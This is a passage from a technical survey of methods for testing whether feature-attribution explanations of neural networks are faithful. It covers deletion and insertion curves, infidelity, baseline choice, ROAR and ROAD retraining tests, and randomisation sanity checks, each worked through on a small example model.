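The small model shows why a researcher needs both measures. The rationale $\{x_1\}$ has a comprehensiveness of 3 and a sufficiency of 2. Adding $x_2$ raises comprehensiveness to 5, the highest possible value, because removing $x_2$ also eliminates the contribution of $x_3$. The rationale $\{x_1, x_2\}$ therefore has perfect comprehensiveness even though it omits $x_3$, which the model uses. Sufficiency reveals the omission by staying at 2, since $x_2$ adds nothing without $x_3$. Only the full set brings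 sufficiency to zero.

To score an attribution this way, DeYoung and colleagues turn it into a rationale by keeping the top-scoring words, as many as people marked on average in that dataset. Because the result depends on that cut-off, they also average the measures over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Both versions use the attribution scores only to select words.

They compared LIME, gradients and attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that set how much each word contributes to a combined summary of the text. As a control, they gave the words random scores and averaged the results over ten runs. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. On one of those six, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 0.437, compared with 0.081 for random scores. Attention weights did little better than random scores on several datasets.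 On a fact-checking dataset, for example, their comprehensiveness was 0.037, compared with 0.034 for random scores. On the sentence-pair dataset, their sufficiency (where lower is better) was 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for random scores.

LIME does well on this test, but the test suits it, because LIME also gets its scores by deleting words and recording the output. Similarly, RISE, which masks pixels, should do well on a test that masks pixels. Such results show that a method accurately estimates the effects of deletion or masking, but not that those effects are what the user wants to know.

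### Tests that use the size of the scores

None of the tests so far can distinguish $(3,2,2)$ from $(3,1,1)$. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out that an attribution can be read as a ranking, as a selection of important features, or as a set of predictions about how much the output will change. They place faithfulness correlation and infidelity, two of the tests they examine, in the last category.

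Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness correlation. An experimenter picks a subset size, draws random subsets $S$ of that size, and sets the features in each subset to the baseline. For each subset, the attribution $\phi$ gives a predicted drop, the sum of its scores for those features, and the model gives an actual drop. The result is the correlation between the two:

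$$\mu_F = \operatorname*{corr}_{S}\left(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{[S \to \text{baseline}]})\right)$$

The best possible value is 1. Correlation uses the sizes of the scores, but only relative to each other. Doubling every score doesn't change the correlation. Neither does adding a constant to every score, because all subsets have the same number of features.

This looseness matters for the small model. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 3, 2 and 2. The gradient-times-input scores $(3,2,2)$ match these drops exactly, but the Shapley values $(3,1,1)$ also have a correlation of 1 with them. Removing two features at a time lowers the output by 5, 5 and 2. Gradient times input predicts 5, 5 and 4, Shapley values predict 4, 4 and 2, and both correlations are again 1. Even the scores $(1,0,0)$, which imply that $x_2$ and $x_3$ have no effect, have a correlation of 1 in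 both tests.

Pooling all seven subsets of one, two and three features separates the two attributions, giving a correlation of 0.85 for gradient times input and 0.94 for Shapley values. Bhatt and colleagues instead fix the subset size, and a study that does so should report the size. They also warn that the estimate may be inaccurate because it uses only a sample of the possible subsets.

Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, compares the predicted and actual changes directly:

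$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\big(I^{\top}\phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\right]$$

Here $I$ is a perturbation, the amount subtracted from each feature, and the experimenter chooses which perturbations to use and how often. The term $I^{\top}\phi$ predicts the change in the model's output by multiplying each score by the change in its feature and adding up the results. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction, so zero is best. Each $\phi_i$ is an effect per unit of change, so scores that represent total contributions need rescaling first. In the small model every feature falls from 1 to 0, so the effect per unit equals the total contribution.

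Unlike correlation, infidelity uses the absolute size of every score and ignores their order. When one feature at a time is removed, the attribution $(3,1,1)$ has errors of 0, 1 and 1, for an infidelity of $\tfrac{2}{3}$. The attribution $(2,3,2)$ wrongly puts $x_2$ first, but its errors are 1, 1 and 0, so its infidelity is also $\tfrac{2}{3}$. A deletion curve would separate the two at the first removal, because only $(3,1,1)$ puts the right feature first.

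### How the choice of perturbation picks the winner

Gradient times input and Shapley values can differ in infidelity, but which method scores better depends on how many features the experimenter removes together. The table shows average infidelity over all subsets of each size.

| Features removed together | Gradient times input $(3,2,2)$ | Shapley values $(3,1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 2/3 |
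| Two | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| All three | 4 | 0 |

Gradient times input predicts each single drop exactly but overestimates the full drop by 2, for a squared error of 4. Shapley values predict the full drop exactly. The model and both attributions are the same in the first row and the last.

Yeh and colleagues prove that this happens in general. For each of several familiar explanation methods, they find a perturbation that makes the method optimal:

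- Very small changes to one feature at a time favour the plain gradient.
- Setting one feature at a time to zero favours occlusion, which scores each feature by the drop it causes. In the small model this gives the same numbers as gradient times input, because the output changes at a constant rate as any single feature changes.
- Removing subsets with the weights used in the Shapley formula favours Shapley values.
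- Moving the whole input to the baseline at once favours every method whose scores add up to the total change, including integrated gradients and LRP.

Yeh and colleagues removed square patches from images, arguing that removing scattered pixels loses little information because the neighbouring pixels remain. They then built a new method, Square, to minimise infidelity under that perturbation. On images of handwritten digits, Square had an infidelity of 0.46, compared with 1.20 for an approximate version of Shapley values and 1.88 for integrated gradients. They acknowledge that Square's win was expected. When they switched to the perturbation from the Shapley formula, Shapley values had the lowest infidelity.

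The perturbation should therefore match the question the explanation is meant to answer. An applicant who wants to know whether correcting one entry on a loan form would have changed the score needs an attribution that does well when one feature is removed. An auditor who wants to divide the whole difference between two applicants' scores among the features needs one that does well when every feature changes together. A single infidelity value reported without its perturbation is incomplete, because the choice of perturbation determines how attributions rank.

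### Why a correct total is no test

Some studies check an attribution for completeness (the last row of the table above) by removing all the features at once. For integrated gradients and Shapley values, the result follows from their formulas, so it is known in advance. Sarpong and Commey describe such a property as a theorem about the method, not a prediction about a particular dataset or network. Testing it can reveal a bug in the software or too rough an approximation of the integral, but it can't provide evidence that the attribution is faithful.

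A bad attribution can also easily have the correct total. In the small model, $(0,0,5)$ adds up to 5 but gives no credit to the most important feature. Splitting the output equally also gives a total of 5, and it uses no information about the model except its output. Both attributions have zero infidelity when all three features are removed together.

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) starts with an input in which every value is at the baseline, then restores groups of values in a fixed order, such as the seasonal pattern and then the recent trend. It credits each group with the change in the forecast when that group is restored. The changes must add up to the full difference, since each begins where the last one ended, but each group's share can depend on the order. In the small model, restoring $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ in that order gives contributions of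 3, 0 and 2, while restoring $x_3$ before $x_2$ moves the 2 from $x_3$ to $x_2$ and leaves the total at 5.

A weaker version of the problem affects methods trained on a metric. Møller and colleagues train a network to produce attributions with the largest possible insertion area. The network's score on new images is a real result, because the training could have failed to generalise to them. It shows that the optimisation worked, but it is not independent evidence that insertion area measures faithfulness. Møller and colleagues treat that as an assumption, as their title suggests, and also report the method's results on other tests, including one for stability.

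### Reporting the comparison with random order

Kechyn's small, single-author study reports its removal tests more fully than many larger studies do. The model forecasts 174,685 sales series, one for each combination of shop and product. Kechyn drew 30 of these series at random and ran deletion and insertion on each. A forecast has no correct class whose probability should fall, so the tests measure how far the forecast moves in either direction. The result for each series is the gap between the curve for the attribution and the curve for random order.

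The average gap was 0.217 for deletion and 0.271 for insertion. Kechyn tested whether each average differed from zero and found $p = 0.00003$ for deletion and $p = 0.003$ for insertion. The reported statistics imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.13 to 0.31 for deletion and 0.10 to 0.44 for insertion. These intervals are more useful than the $p$-values because they show how large the advantage over random order might be, though the insertion interval is wide.

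Kechyn also reports the spread between series, which many papers leave out. The standard deviation was 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion, at least as large as the averages. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the attribution does worse than random order on nearly one series in five for deletion and on more than one in four for insertion. A shop manager therefore can't assume that the explanation for any one product is a good one. Kechyn says that the result holds for the method across many series, not for each series. Plotting all 30 gaps would have shown the variation directly.

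Five repetitions with different random seeds gave deletion gaps from 0.216 to 0.263 and insertion gaps from 0.269 to 0.284. The seeds changed only the background sample, the set of reference inputs that SHAP uses in place of missing values. The narrow ranges show that this sample matters little, but they don't measure how much the gaps would vary with different series or a retrained network, because every repetition used the same 30 series and the same trained network. Similarly, Petsiuk and colleagues report RISE's deletion area as 0.1076 ± 0.0005, but that margin comes from three runs with different random masks and doesn't measure variation between photographs. A study should state what each repetition changed, and it should train the network more than once if its claim is about a type of network.

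The test also appears to rank values by their individual SHAP scores, while the explanation that Kechyn proposes is the set of group contributions that add up to the forecast. Evidence for the individual scores doesn't carry over to the group contributions, so a removal test should use the same scores that the user will see.

The number of random orders matters too. In the small model, two of the six orders start with $x_1$, so a single random draw has a one-in-three chance of matching the best possible curve. Averaging over many draws removes that luck, but a flawed order can still beat the average. The order $x_2, x_1, x_3$ starts with the wrong feature, yet its deletion area of 1.83 is better than the random average of 2.06.

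## When removal creates inputs the model has never seen

A removal test runs the network on damaged inputs, such as photographs with grey holes or sentences with missing words. When the output falls, the network may have lost information it was using, or it may have reacted to damage unlike anything in its training. The test can't distinguish these causes, because the curve of output against the amount removed is the same in both cases.

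A small change to the model $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ shows how damage alone can move the output. Suppose that $x_2$ and $x_3$ were equal in every training example. Training then has no way to tell $f$ apart from

$$g = 3x_1 + 2x_2x_3 - 4(x_2 - x_3)^2$$

because the last term is zero whenever $x_2$ and $x_3$ are equal. At $(1,1,1)$ both models give 5. Setting $x_2$ alone to zero lowers $f$ to 3 but lowers $g$ to $-1$, a drop of 6, which is twice the drop from removing $x_1$. The 4 in the formula is an accident, since any other number would have fitted the training data equally well, yet it makes $x_2$ look like the most important feature.

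An attribution that reflects this drop accurately describes how $g$ behaves on an input that never occurs, so it doesn't help anyone understand the model's ordinary decisions.

The effect can be very large in real networks. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested a network that correctly classified 76.68% of photographs from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so lost information accounts for only about 13 of the 76 percentage points that the first network lost.

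### The baseline can decide the winner

The choice of baseline matters even for the original model $f$, which follows the same formula on every input. With a baseline of zero, removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 3 and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 2. Researchers often use a feature's average value instead. If $x_1$ averages 0.5, replacing it with 0.5 lowers the output by only 1.5, and $x_2$ becomes the more important feature. The best order in the deletion test also changes. With the zero baseline, it was $x_1, x_2, x_3$. With 0.5 as the baseline for $x_1$, that order has an area of 2.75, and $x_2, x_1, x_3$ is better, with a smaller area of 2.58. Both baselines are valid, because zero compares $x_1$ with having none of it and 0.5 compares it with a typical case.

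Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, studied this on ResNet50, a standard image classifier. They ran more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and scored the heatmaps with the deletion test, using eleven baselines. Some baselines replaced the removed pixels with one colour, such as black or the dataset's average. Others used random noise or pixels from the same photograph that had been shuffled or averaged, and others scrambled the image's frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed with the baseline, so a researcher could choose one that put a favoured method first. The rankings were just as unstable on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches.

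They show that the problem exists even for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its features. With a zero baseline, removing feature $i$ lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, its weight times its value. The best deletion order therefore ranks features by that product, as gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all do. Another baseline adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the feature. This changes the output by $w_i/2$ on average, so the best order depends only on the weights. A feature with weight 1 and value 10 therefore comes before a feature with weight 3 and value 1 under the zero baseline, but after it under the noise baseline.

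Picard and colleagues conclude that the noise baseline favours the plain gradient, which for a linear model is the list of weights. Their proof seems to have the order backwards. Noise that averages 0.5 raises the output wherever the weight is positive, so applying it first to the inputs with the most negative weights makes the output fall fastest. Their broader point still holds, because the best ranking differs between the two baselines.

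Insertion gave much steadier rankings than deletion on ResNet50. Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each altered image was, using its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was still out-of-distribution, while about 80% of the deletion score came from steps at which it was still fairly familiar. Insertion starts from an image that consists entirely of baseline, so it rewards whichever method makes the image familiar to the network fastest. Its rankings may be steady because they mostly measure that. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area to get a more stable score, but the resulting rankings still varied across ten baselines.

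Picard and colleagues argue that a good baseline should remove information and keep the image familiar to the model. None of the eleven baselines they tested did both, and those that removed more information tended to produce stranger images. Plain fillers are not neutral either, because ResNet50 confidently assigned a class to most of the baseline images they showed it, although a person would see nothing in them.

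Filling the holes with realistic content from an image generator can put back the evidence the test was meant to remove. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful heatmap highlights the snow, the test removes it, and the generator paints in more snow. The output hardly changes, so the faithful heatmap gets a poor score. In another example, the generator produced nearly the same picture from a scattered mask and a more structured one, so two very different attributions would receive similar scores.

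Their own remedy is to compute a separate baseline image for each network. If $h(x)$ is the list of activations that the network passes to its last layer, they search for

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \|h(x)\|^2$$

while holding the image's mix of coarse and fine detail to the average for the dataset. The result is a picture that gives the last layer almost nothing to work with. It removed more information than the existing baselines for a given degree of unfamiliarity. Part of this success follows from the design, because the measure of unfamiliarity also uses the network's activations, and an image with activations near zero can't be very far from the training images with the smallest ones. The search may also miss the best image. And a better trade-off doesn't show that the new baseline ranks attributions correctly, since nobody knows the right ranking for these photographs.

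### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues took a different approach and made the damage familiar. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
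5. Repeat with other percentages, and train several networks at each one.

The new network has seen average-coloured pixels throughout its training, so it can learn to ignore them. If its accuracy still falls, the removed pixels probably held information that the remaining ones did not. A larger fall gives the attribution a better score.

They first tried the test on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative, and a ranking that deliberately put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were a good one. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones were left.

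They then applied ROAR to ImageNet and two other photograph collections, one of birds and one of food. Three common methods had appeared to work without retraining: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Under ROAR, all three methods did worse than a random ranking on every collection and at every percentage from 10 to 90. They also did no better than a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network.

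SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute attributions for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores, and VarGrad takes the variance of the unsquared scores. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the scores without squaring them, did worse than random.

These results don't prove that integrated gradients is unfaithful, because ROAR doesn't test the network that the attribution explains. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that retrained networks provide more information about which features matter in the dataset than about one particular model. Hooker and colleagues accept that the networks differ, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't cover cases where accuracy remains high.

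Accuracy after retraining can stay high because features are redundant. In the data where $x_2$ always equals $x_3$, a model that computes $3x_1 + 2x_2^2$ ignores $x_3$, so a faithful attribution gives $x_2$ a high score and $x_3$ zero. But a network retrained without $x_2$ uses $x_3$ instead and loses no accuracy. An attribution that swapped the scores of these two features would therefore get the same ROAR score. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing several different percentages of the features and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once every copy of the information is gone. This can reveal that the data contain copies, but not which copy the original model used.

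*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If an attribution finds the dog and the test removes it, a dog-shaped hole remains, and the retrained network can learn to label that shape "dog". Accuracy then stays high, so the attribution gets a bad score even though it found the dog. Random removal leaves no such outline, which may partly explain why random rankings beat common methods.

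Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks at each of five percentages, or 25 networks per method and dataset. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods with three runs at each percentage, or 120 trainings. That was too many for ImageNet, so the paper reports ROAR only on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images.

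### Why blurry heatmaps do well

A heatmap can score well on ROAR without containing any information about the network. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two ways of removing pixels at random from photographs of 200 bird species. One removed scattered pixels and the other a single rectangle of the same total area. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained networks.

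| Share of pixels removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The rectangle is a much better explanation by ROAR's standard, even though it was placed blindly. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so a network can still use the pixels around scattered gaps, but a rectangle can remove the whole bird.

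Song and colleagues then blurred real heatmaps before running the test. They tested nine kinds of heatmap on three image collections, with three percentages of pixels removed, for 81 comparisons. Gaussian blur lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of them. Blurring uses only the finished heatmap, so it can't add information about the network. This follows from the data processing inequality, which states that processing a signal can't increase what it reveals about its source. Some of the differences were small, and the 81 comparisons are not independent, but a result this consistent is hard to dismiss.

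The unblurred maps followed the same pattern. Song and colleagues measured each map's roughness by how much neighbouring pixels differ, and this measure explained between 82% and 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy. The effect had already appeared incidentally in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). The paper's method scored slightly below two methods with smooth maps on ROAR, and smoothing its maps closed the gap.

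Some of the advantage of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two winners in the original ROAR study, may come from the shape of the holes they left. Hooker and colleagues observed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image. Song and colleagues recommend reporting roughness alongside the score. A random map with the same degree of blur would also be a fairer control than scattered random pixels, because it would show how much shape alone affects the score. The evidence so far comes from images, and the bias may differ in text, where a gap of one word can matter as much as a gap of ten.

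### Filling in the gaps, or training with them

Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD (RemOve And Debias) in 2022 to address both the telltale holes and the computation that retraining requires. ROAD estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours, adds a little noise, and runs the original network on the result. The filled area blends into its surroundings, so its outline reveals less information. Because ROAD needs no retraining, it tests the same network that the user wants explained.

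But an estimate based on neighbouring pixels keeps some of the information that the test is supposed to remove, which is the trade-off that Picard and colleagues describe. The preference for blur also persists with ROAD. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment using ROAD, Gaussian blur improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than with ROAR.

*F-Fidelity*, by Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025), fine-tunes the network on inputs with random parts masked, then runs the removal test on the fine-tuned version. Because the masks are random, they carry no information about the class, unlike the holes in ROAR. The same fine-tuned network can be used to test every attribution method in the comparison, whereas ROAR needs a new set of networks for each. The fine-tuned network still differs slightly from the original, so a researcher should at least check that the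 two agree on intact inputs.

A developer can avoid needing a second network by building masking into the original model's training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model trained this way. Training replaces a random share of the text, from none to all of it, with a marker for missing text, and the model learns to restore the original. Removing a word later means putting the same marker in its place. Madsen and colleagues therefore regard the altered text as in-distribution by construction, and the model being tested is the one people use.

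Training with random masking is a strong but incomplete answer to the original confound. Random masking rarely hides every noun in a paragraph and nothing else, for example, so an attribution can still select a pattern of gaps that was rare in training. The approach also can't help with a network that has already been trained in the ordinary way. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. It has other interpretability constraints, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of masking on performance.

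Training with masking makes masked inputs familiar, but the effect of removing a feature still depends on a baseline, which the training data now determine. For example, a network might be trained with masking to reproduce the outputs of $3x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, on data where $x_1$ averages 0.5 and varies independently of the other features. When $x_1$ is hidden at $(1,1,1)$, the best guess for the output is $3 \times 0.5 + 2 = 3.5$, so removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 1.5, the same as replacing it with its average. If $x_2$ always equals $x_3$, hiding $x_2$ doesn't change the output, because the network can infer it from $x_3$. The test therefore measures how much the output changes when the network doesn't know a feature. This is a sensible thing to measure, but it differs from the effect of setting the feature to zero, and it brings back the redundancy problem from ROAR.

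### Attributions trained to score well

These repairs all try to make the score more trustworthy. Two papers from 2026 instead take the deletion and insertion curves as given and train a network to produce heatmaps that do well on them. Møller and colleagues call their method Ra-NEM, and Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues call theirs AHA (*Learn to Rank*, 2026). Because a ranking changes in jumps, gradient-based training can't optimize it directly, so both methods replace the sorting step with a smooth approximation.

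They have good reasons to optimise deletion and insertion directly. According to Schinagl and colleagues, earlier trained explainers either imitate the heatmaps of existing methods, and can inherit their biases, or optimise a substitute goal that rests on restrictive assumptions. If researchers are going to judge heatmaps by deletion and insertion anyway, optimising those measures is more direct. Møller and colleagues add that the curves generalise a familiar aim, accounting for the output with as few features as possible. Both methods are also fast. AHA takes 0.016 seconds per image, compared with 1.167 seconds for TIS, its strongest rival on insertion.

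The objection from the previous section, that a good score on the curves mainly confirms that the training worked, applies to both methods. An optimiser will also exploit any flaw in the test, including the network's reactions to unfamiliar inputs. On the model $g$ from the start of this section, an explainer trained to minimise the deletion area would put $x_2$ or $x_3$ first, because breaking their equality makes the output collapse. Schinagl and colleagues warn that an explainer trained on single pixels could learn fine patterns that attack weaknesses in the classifier's architecture and have little to do with what it normally uses. To prevent this, they rank square regions instead of pixels during training, keep changing the size and position of the grid, and penalise isolated peaks. These measures probably help, but they also push the heatmaps towards smooth, compact shapes, which may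 score well on removal tests for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

Møller and colleagues respond to the baseline problem by training with black, blur and random noise as fillers. They then check on a ConvNeXt network whether the result depends on the filler. The scores below are the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better.

| Method | Noise | Black | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
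| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, which Møller and colleagues take as a sign of stability. But they tested with the same three fillers they used in training. Training without one of them and then testing on it would have been much more informative. Their score is also the difference of areas that Picard and colleagues found to depend on the baseline when they tried a wider range of baselines.

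Even with this advantage, the trained methods don't always score best. Ra-NEM came first on three of four networks but fifth on the older VGG16, where it was 0.139 behind RISE. On a vision transformer, AHA had a better deletion area than TIS (0.138 against 0.142) but a worse insertion area (0.611 against 0.638). It beat TIS on both only after three further training steps on each test image. Those steps optimise the same curves that are then used to score the method on that image.

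Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that deletion and insertion are proxy measures. To show that their results aren't an artefact of the objective, they also report ROAD scores and test how well the heatmaps match the outlines of objects. ROAD is another removal test, so it probably shares some of the same weaknesses. Matching outlines tests plausibility, and it is particularly weak evidence here because AHA's explainer contains a separate vision network, larger than the classifier it explains. That network could supply sharp outlines whether or not the classifier uses them. Ra-NEM's explainer works from the classifier's internal representations, which ties its heatmaps more closely to the model.

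How much the objection matters depends on what the heatmap is for. The deletion curve measures how quickly a classifier fails as regions are blacked out, so a method trained on it is the right tool for an engineer who wants to know which regions to black out to cause that failure. But the curve is only a proxy for what the classifier relies on in ordinary photographs. For that purpose, the method also needs to pass a test that wasn't used in its training.

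## Randomised models and planted answers

Some tests change the model instead of removing parts of the input. They either destroy what the model learned or train it on data whose designer knows which features matter. These tests don't require photographs with parts removed, but they make their own assumptions.

### Scrambling the network

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. It doesn't use a trained model, so it can't explain one. Yet *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that its output closely resembles the heatmaps of some explanation methods. The paper proposed two checks that an edge detector would fail.

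The first check replaces the network's parameters, the numbers set by training, with random ones:

1. Compute a heatmap with the trained network.
2. Randomise the layer nearest the output and compute the heatmap again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue to the first layer.
4. At each step, measure how similar the new heatmap is to the original.

If a heatmap stays the same when the network's weights are randomised, it can't depend on anything the network learned. In a variant of this test, the experimenter randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others.

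The second check shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. This network can memorise each image's label, but it can't learn which features make a digit a 7. Adebayo and colleagues trained each such network to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same heatmap of a CT scan as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the heatmap would explain nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

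They ran the first check on Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages, and on small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). They ran the label check only on the two small collections. To compare heatmaps they used four measures:

- the rank correlation of the pixel scores
- the same correlation after dropping the minus signs
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images
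- a correlation between the edge directions in the two maps

Adebayo and colleagues count the plain gradient and Grad-CAM as passing because their maps changed when the network was randomised. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was randomised. Grad-CAM's pass is less clear, because its Inception v3 heatmaps, as measured by SSIM, stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

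For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation between signed attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The correlation between their absolute values stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation. The model $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ shows how dropping signs can hide a change. Reversing the signs of both parameters gives $-3x_1 - 2x_2x_3$, which negates the output on every input. At $(1,1,1)$, gradient times input changes from $(3,2,2)$ to $(-3,-2,-2)$. The rank correlation between these two attributions is $-1$ with signs and $+1$ without them.

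The outline remains because these methods multiply by the input. At $(1,0,0)$, gradient times input is $(3,0,0)$ for the original model and $(p,0,0)$ for any model of the form $px_1 + qx_2x_3$. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black and have a value of zero, so they score zero whatever the network has learned, and the digit stands out against them.

The network's architecture can also produce edges in a gradient map without training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby pattern detectors are active. The same detectors are active throughout a uniform area, but a different set is active at an edge, so the gradient changes there even when the detectors are random.

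A method that fails this check is unsuitable for finding faults in a particular model, because it would produce the same heatmap for a good model and a broken one. Passing proves much less, since a method that assigned new random numbers to the pixels every time would change completely at each step and pass easily. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes low similarity on this check as a sign that the regions in its heatmaps are what the model sees. Low similarity does rule out a heatmap that ignores the parameters, but it can't show that the highlighted regions are the right ones.

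### Noise also lowers the similarity

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that the randomisation check conflicts with removal tests. They replaced the highest-scoring patches in 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and recorded the fall in the output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on this test, but did poorly on the randomisation check.

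Part of the reason lies in the formula for SSIM, which multiplies two terms. One compares the average scores of two patches $A$ and $B$, and equals 1 when the averages match. The other compares their patterns:

$$\frac{C + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{C + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

Here $\mathrm{var}$ is a patch's variance, $\mathrm{cov}$ is the covariance of the two patches, and $C$ is a small constant. Suppose both patches have the same average and a variance of 0.04, and $C = 0.0009$. If the patches are identical, the covariance is also 0.04 and the SSIM is 1. If they are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the SSIM is $0.0009/0.0809$, or about 0.01. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the covariance isn't negative, no pair of maps has a lower expected SSIM than an unrelated pair. Random noise is unrelated to everything, so it gets close to the best possible score. The raw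 gradients of deep networks resemble noise, and the check can't separate the effect of that noise from the effect of randomising the model.

They also argue that a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same, because randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact until the end. For example, a network with four input features might have lower layers that compute $h_1 = x_1$ and $h_2 = x_2x_3$ and ignore $x_4$, and a top layer that outputs $3h_1 + 2h_2$. Randomising the top layer gives $ph_1 + qh_2$, which still ignores $x_4$. If every feature is 1, gradient times input goes from $(3,2,2,0)$ to $(p,q,q,0)$. A method that moved credit to $x_4$ would look more sensitive to the parameters, but it would be wrong.

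The same thing happens in real networks. Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of VGG-16 and found that areas such as a lake surface, grass and skin remained irrelevant in the LRP heatmaps. They also calculated that, with random weights, a group of units responding a tenth as strongly as another group of the same size has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a unit in the next layer. Strongly responding regions therefore tend to dominate the heatmap both before and after randomisation.

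Randomising one layer barely changes how some networks behave. ResNet-34, for example, has skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer unaltered. After Binder and colleagues randomised one of its late layers, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original ones. The LRP heatmap hardly changed, which was correct because the network still behaved in much the same way.

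Binder and colleagues conclude that the check can show whether randomisation affects an explanation at all, but that researchers should not use it to rank methods that pass. Five of the six researchers helped to develop LRP, the method that benefits most from this conclusion, but their arguments about SSIM and lower layers hold for any method. Their removal results are weaker support, because removal tests have their own biases and guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking in the retraining experiments by Hooker and colleagues.

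### Two revised checks

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the check in two ways. The first, Smooth MPRT, averages the heatmaps of 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, to cancel out random variation. It also randomises from the bottom layer up, to remove the lower-layer features that survive in the original version.

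Averaging made the gradient methods look less sensitive, as Binder's argument predicts. But the SSIM gap between the best and worst methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore accounts for roughly a tenth of the gap in these experiments.

The second revision, Efficient MPRT, drops the comparison between heatmaps. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes:

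$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

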